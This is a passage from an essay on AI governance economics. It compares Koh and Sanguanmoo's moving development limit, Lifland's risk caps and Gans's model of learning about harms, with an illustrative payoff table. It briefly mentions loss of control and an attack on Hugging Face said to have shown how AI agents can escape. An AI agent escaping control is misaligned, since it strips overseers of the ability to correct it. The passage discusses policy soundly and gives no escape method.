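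When disasters are rare, developers naturally become weakly optimistic, since every month without one makes them a little more confident. If the harm from a dangerous technology grows much faster with development than the benefit from a safe one, the worst outcome without a strict limit can be arbitrarily bad.

Taxes and subsidies do worse, because a tax high enough to stop a firm today may not stop it if it later becomes more optimistic, and a subsidy encourages a firm to continue after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to drug trials, where a company tests a medicine on more people in each phase, may stop at any time, and needs permission to start the next phase.

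Assuming the worst is useful here because the regulator does so only about the firm and still uses a probability that the technology is harmful. If the regulator also assumed the worst about the technology, it would set the limit at zero, since any development of a harmful technology is worse than none. The result therefore does not show how to regulate AI without probabilities.

The rule targets dangers from the technology itself, such as loss of control. The model has one regulator and one firm but no rival state, and a research arms race appears only as a reason for the firm to take more risks. In the model, the only loss from stopping at the limit is the forgone benefits, whereas in state 2 stopping could lead to domination. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave international coordination to future work.

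A government could also let the limit depend on its rival's progress, much as conditional restraint does. But it would then raise the limit when it found out that the rival was racing, allowing riskier development even if nobody had learned anything reassuring about AI safety.

The assumption that the regulator is more cautious than the firm may also be false. In late 2026 the White House wanted AI companies to press ahead, while Anthropic's chief executive was asking for legislation to slow them down. When a government is more eager than a company, the company's decision to stop no longer implies that the government would have stopped with the same information, so the proof fails.

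Lifland and colleagues have a similar long-term aim of limiting risk directly, based on outside assessments. For example, a rule could require companies to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just under that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, so the regulator's choice of limit matters a great deal. They also warn that an incompetent or malicious government could misapply the rule, because risk assessment is subjective.

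### When delay produces information

A moving limit is useful only if people learn something before they reach it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, distinguishes "lab learning", in which people discover harms by studying AI before its release, from learning by doing, in which harms appear only through use. In his two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second.

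Suppose AI brings 10 points of benefit per period, and there is a 35% chance that it also does 30 points of damage. These numbers are invented. The expected result of full use is then −0.5 per period, so without any learning it would be better not to use AI at all. Learning changes this:

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Use it fully at once: 6 points | Start at about 46% of full use: 1 point |
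| A laboratory study that always finds harm | Wait one period: 6.5 points | Wait one period: 6.5 points |

If people can learn only through use but can stop afterwards, they lose 0.5 points on average in the first period and then have a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second. If they can't stop, full use loses them an average of 1 point over the two periods. Limited use does slightly better than none, because it may reveal the harm before they commit fully. A good laboratory study makes waiting the best choice in both cases.

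The case for delay therefore depends on how much researchers can learn in the meantime. Amodei thinks they can now learn a great deal from current models. But Koh and Sanguanmoo quote computer scientists who argue that safety tests of sufficiently capable AI agents are likely to be "either dangerous or uninformative". If so, a longer delay might teach researchers little about the most capable systems.

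A more serious problem with learning by doing is that people might discover a permanent loss of control over those systems only when it was too late to act. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses and misinformation, which a society can discover and then reduce. His argument for early use applies better to weaker systems. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, taught people a lot about how AI agents can escape, and they recovered from it.

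A government can learn how a rival will respond to restraint only by holding back, so a pause is a case of learning by doing. In Gans's model, trying early is the better choice even for a somewhat pessimistic planner, if the government can still reverse the pause in time. A short pause could be worth trying for that reason alone, but only if the government can see whether its rival slows down too. Otherwise, it could not distinguish a rival that continued in secret from one that was cooperating.
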